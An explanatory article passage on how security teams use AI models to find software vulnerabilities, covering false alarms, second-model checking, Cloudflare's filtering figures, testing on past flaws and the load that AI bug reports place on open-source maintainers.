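Source code also doesn't show how a company has set up its systems. Okta, which sells login software, scanned hundreds of its codebases with the same two restricted models. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels) reports that the models regularly overestimated how serious a finding was, for example by assuming that attackers could reach a program over the internet when they couldn't. Cloudflare has a separate agent look for this kind of information in its internal wiki, tickets and configuration files, but that still misses what employees know and have never written down.

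### Old flaws as examples

A security team can retrieve similar past cases to give a model something more specific to look for. These cases can cover flaws newer than the model's training cutoff or mistakes that one company's programmers tend to make. Okta's researchers tried giving their models hints about previous vulnerabilities. OpenAI and the security consultancy Trail of Bits built a system that reads old CVE records, extracts the pattern behind each one and searches other code for similar flaws. Other agents reject likely false alarms and duplicates, and engineers confirm what is left. Trail of Bits found the models especially good at this work, though OpenAI gives no success rate.

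Aas recommends running such a search before releasing any fix, since attackers can study the patch and look for variants themselves. But old cases don't describe new kinds of flaw, and they may also narrow the search. Cloudflare noticed that its agents tended to drift towards types of attack that had already worked, so it sends them back to neglected areas.

Few companies have enough labelled flaws to train a model further on local data, though that looks like the most direct remedy. A model trained on 30 past flaws could easily learn which team wrote the code instead of what was wrong with it. Zibaeirad and Vieira's models didn't learn to tell vulnerable code from patched code even with much larger public datasets. If only the model's base rate is wrong, moving the cut-off takes less work than further training. Cleaner labels help, but they take expert time, which is usually scarce.

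Microsoft engineers wrote a plugin for the part of Windows that manages log files, because the company doesn't expect general models to learn its file system's private rules. The plugin encodes how these files are laid out and in what order Windows checks them, so it can build a file to trigger a suspected flaw. An engineer can edit the plugin when the rules change, whereas a fine-tuned model would need retraining.

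### Asking a second model

Models tend to report bugs whether or not the code contains any, and vague suspicions vastly outnumber solid findings, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026). False alarms were more common in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. Cloudflare therefore has another agent try to disprove each finding. This agent uses a different model and can't report findings of its own. Cisco's published guidance similarly describes models' claims as "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Axios reports that Cisco got better results by having a model state claims in a checkable form and then check them than by telling it to be careful.

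A second model helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's, but models often make the same mistakes. In Hu and colleagues' study, all six models wrongly flagged many of the same safe functions. Microsoft treats a finding as more credible if a second model tries and fails to refute it, which is reasonable when the second model knows the relevant facts. But the models that wrongly flagged Fort's patched FreeBSD function lacked a fact from another file, and a second model without that fact would probably have agreed with them.

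Cloudflare's figures show how much filtering a large scan needs:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw suspicions from the main scanning system | 20,799 |
| Left after another agent tried to disprove them | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from a second scanning system | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low-risk or assigned to the wrong codebase | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

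Nearly 40% of the combined findings were duplicates. Cloudflare built separate agents to decide whether two complicated reports described the same bug, because doing so took judgement. The table doesn't show how many of the 7,245 findings the engineers confirmed, or how many real flaws the filters threw away.

Okta publishes no such counts, but it describes the human effort. It ran four different sequences of scanning steps with both models and accepted that this would produce duplicates and more false alarms. Its engineers needed many weeks to sort, reproduce and report the findings, and only people judged findings that might deserve a CVE number. The best results came when someone who knew the code steered an agent towards a risky part of it. Sometimes the agent's report was wrong, but an expert who followed it up found a real flaw nearby.

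All these accounts come from companies describing their own systems, and outsiders can't check private code. The companies also sell security products, so they have reason to make their methods look good. They all report that the work took a great deal of expert time, which is more convincing than their success rates because it does little to advertise the technology.

### Testing on one's own past flaws

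A security team can use its company's bug records to measure how well a model finds flaws in the company's own code, which a published benchmark can't measure. The team restores the code to its state before each known flaw was fixed, runs the model-based scanner and counts how many of the flaws it finds. Microsoft did this for two Windows components. The scanner found 27 of 28 flaws recorded over five years in the log-file system and all seven in the network code.

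These samples are small. A scanner that caught only 65% of flaws would still find seven out of seven about once in 20 tries. Microsoft itself cautions that the results don't predict what share of future flaws the system will find. The test may also be contaminated. Windows source code is private, but descriptions of its flaws are often public, and Microsoft used past CVEs and their patches to help build its agents. If those included the 35 test cases, the agents had an unfair advantage.

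A company can make its own test cleaner by choosing flaws that it fixed internally and never published, and by keeping them out of the hints and documents it gives the model. It should also run the scanner on the fixed versions, since a scanner that flags everything would find every old flaw. The test will still overstate how well the scanner finds the hardest flaws, because the company's records contain only flaws that somebody has already found.

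### The people who receive the reports

Much of a company's software comes from open-source projects, so a scan of its own systems will also turn up suspected flaws in other people's code. If the company sends these on unchecked, the maintainers have to do the checking. *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an article from the OpenSSL project in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the encryption library received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. At half a working day each, 70 would take 35 working days a month, too much for one full-time person. Of just over 400 reports in the past 12 months, 43 led to a published CVE. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that nobody can exploit a defect than to show that somebody can.

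Better models have made AI bug reports more accurate, but developers still need a lot of time to assess them. Aas writes that most AI reports in 2025 were worthless, while those in 2026 usually point to a real bug but often get its severity wrong. Stenberg estimates that curl's developers need hours or days to assess each report, and that the good ones take longer. Reports also rarely include a fix.

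Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how much checking achieves. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% kept a high or critical rating. Without this review, maintainers who trusted the model's ratings would have wrongly treated more than a third of the findings as urgent. Patching was slow even after review. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

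Several people using the same tool also send the same report. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. curl ended its payments for bug reports early in 2026, and Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October after a surge in invalid ones. Google will review the programme in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. A Linux Foundation survey covered by Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* found that burnout is now the top concern of maintainers on large projects.

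Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Any company that scans its open-source components could do the same on a smaller scale by reproducing each finding, comparing it with the project's documentation and known issues, and attaching a test and a proposed fix.

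### Which jobs to give the model

The risk of using a poorly matched model depends on what happens after it makes a mistake.

| Job | When the model misses something | When the model raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, with a test for every finding | The flaw stays, as it would have without the search | The test rejects it, at the cost of some computing time |
| Ranking alarms for people | A real alarm drops down the queue | Someone wastes time on it |
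| Deciding alone, with no test | The flaw or attack gets through, and nobody looks again | The system blocks or changes something harmless |

The safest way to start is to have the model search for flaws that a test can confirm, even in code that looks nothing like its training data. If the fit is poor, the team may get few findings for its money, but those that pass the test will mostly be real. The team should keep its other checks and shouldn't count code as reviewed because the model found nothing there.

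Ranking is riskier but can save a lot of time. A team that could check only 100 of the 1,070 alarms in the earlier example would find seven or eight real flaws if it picked them at random. If the model put half of the 80 real flaws in its top 100, the team would find 40. A wrong base rate doesn't make the ranking worse, but a model that doesn't know an unwritten company rule can rank a breach of it near the bottom. The team should therefore also check some low-ranked alarms at random. Random checks would also show when a malware detector is confidently wrong about typical-looking files, which sorting by unusualness can miss.

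A company needs much stronger evidence from its own systems before it lets a model decide alone, including an estimate of what the model misses. Closing alarms automatically saves the most work, but the agent that dismissed most of the false alarms on a Java benchmark also dismissed many real flaws, especially those involving weak encryption. After checking a few hundred of its past verdicts, a company could let such an agent close alarms about unused variables, for example, and still send every alarm about encryption to a person.

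Automatic repair carries a similar risk. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few that went out fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare's system now runs a test before and after each patch and blocks any patch that fails. A person must also review each change before it goes into the product.
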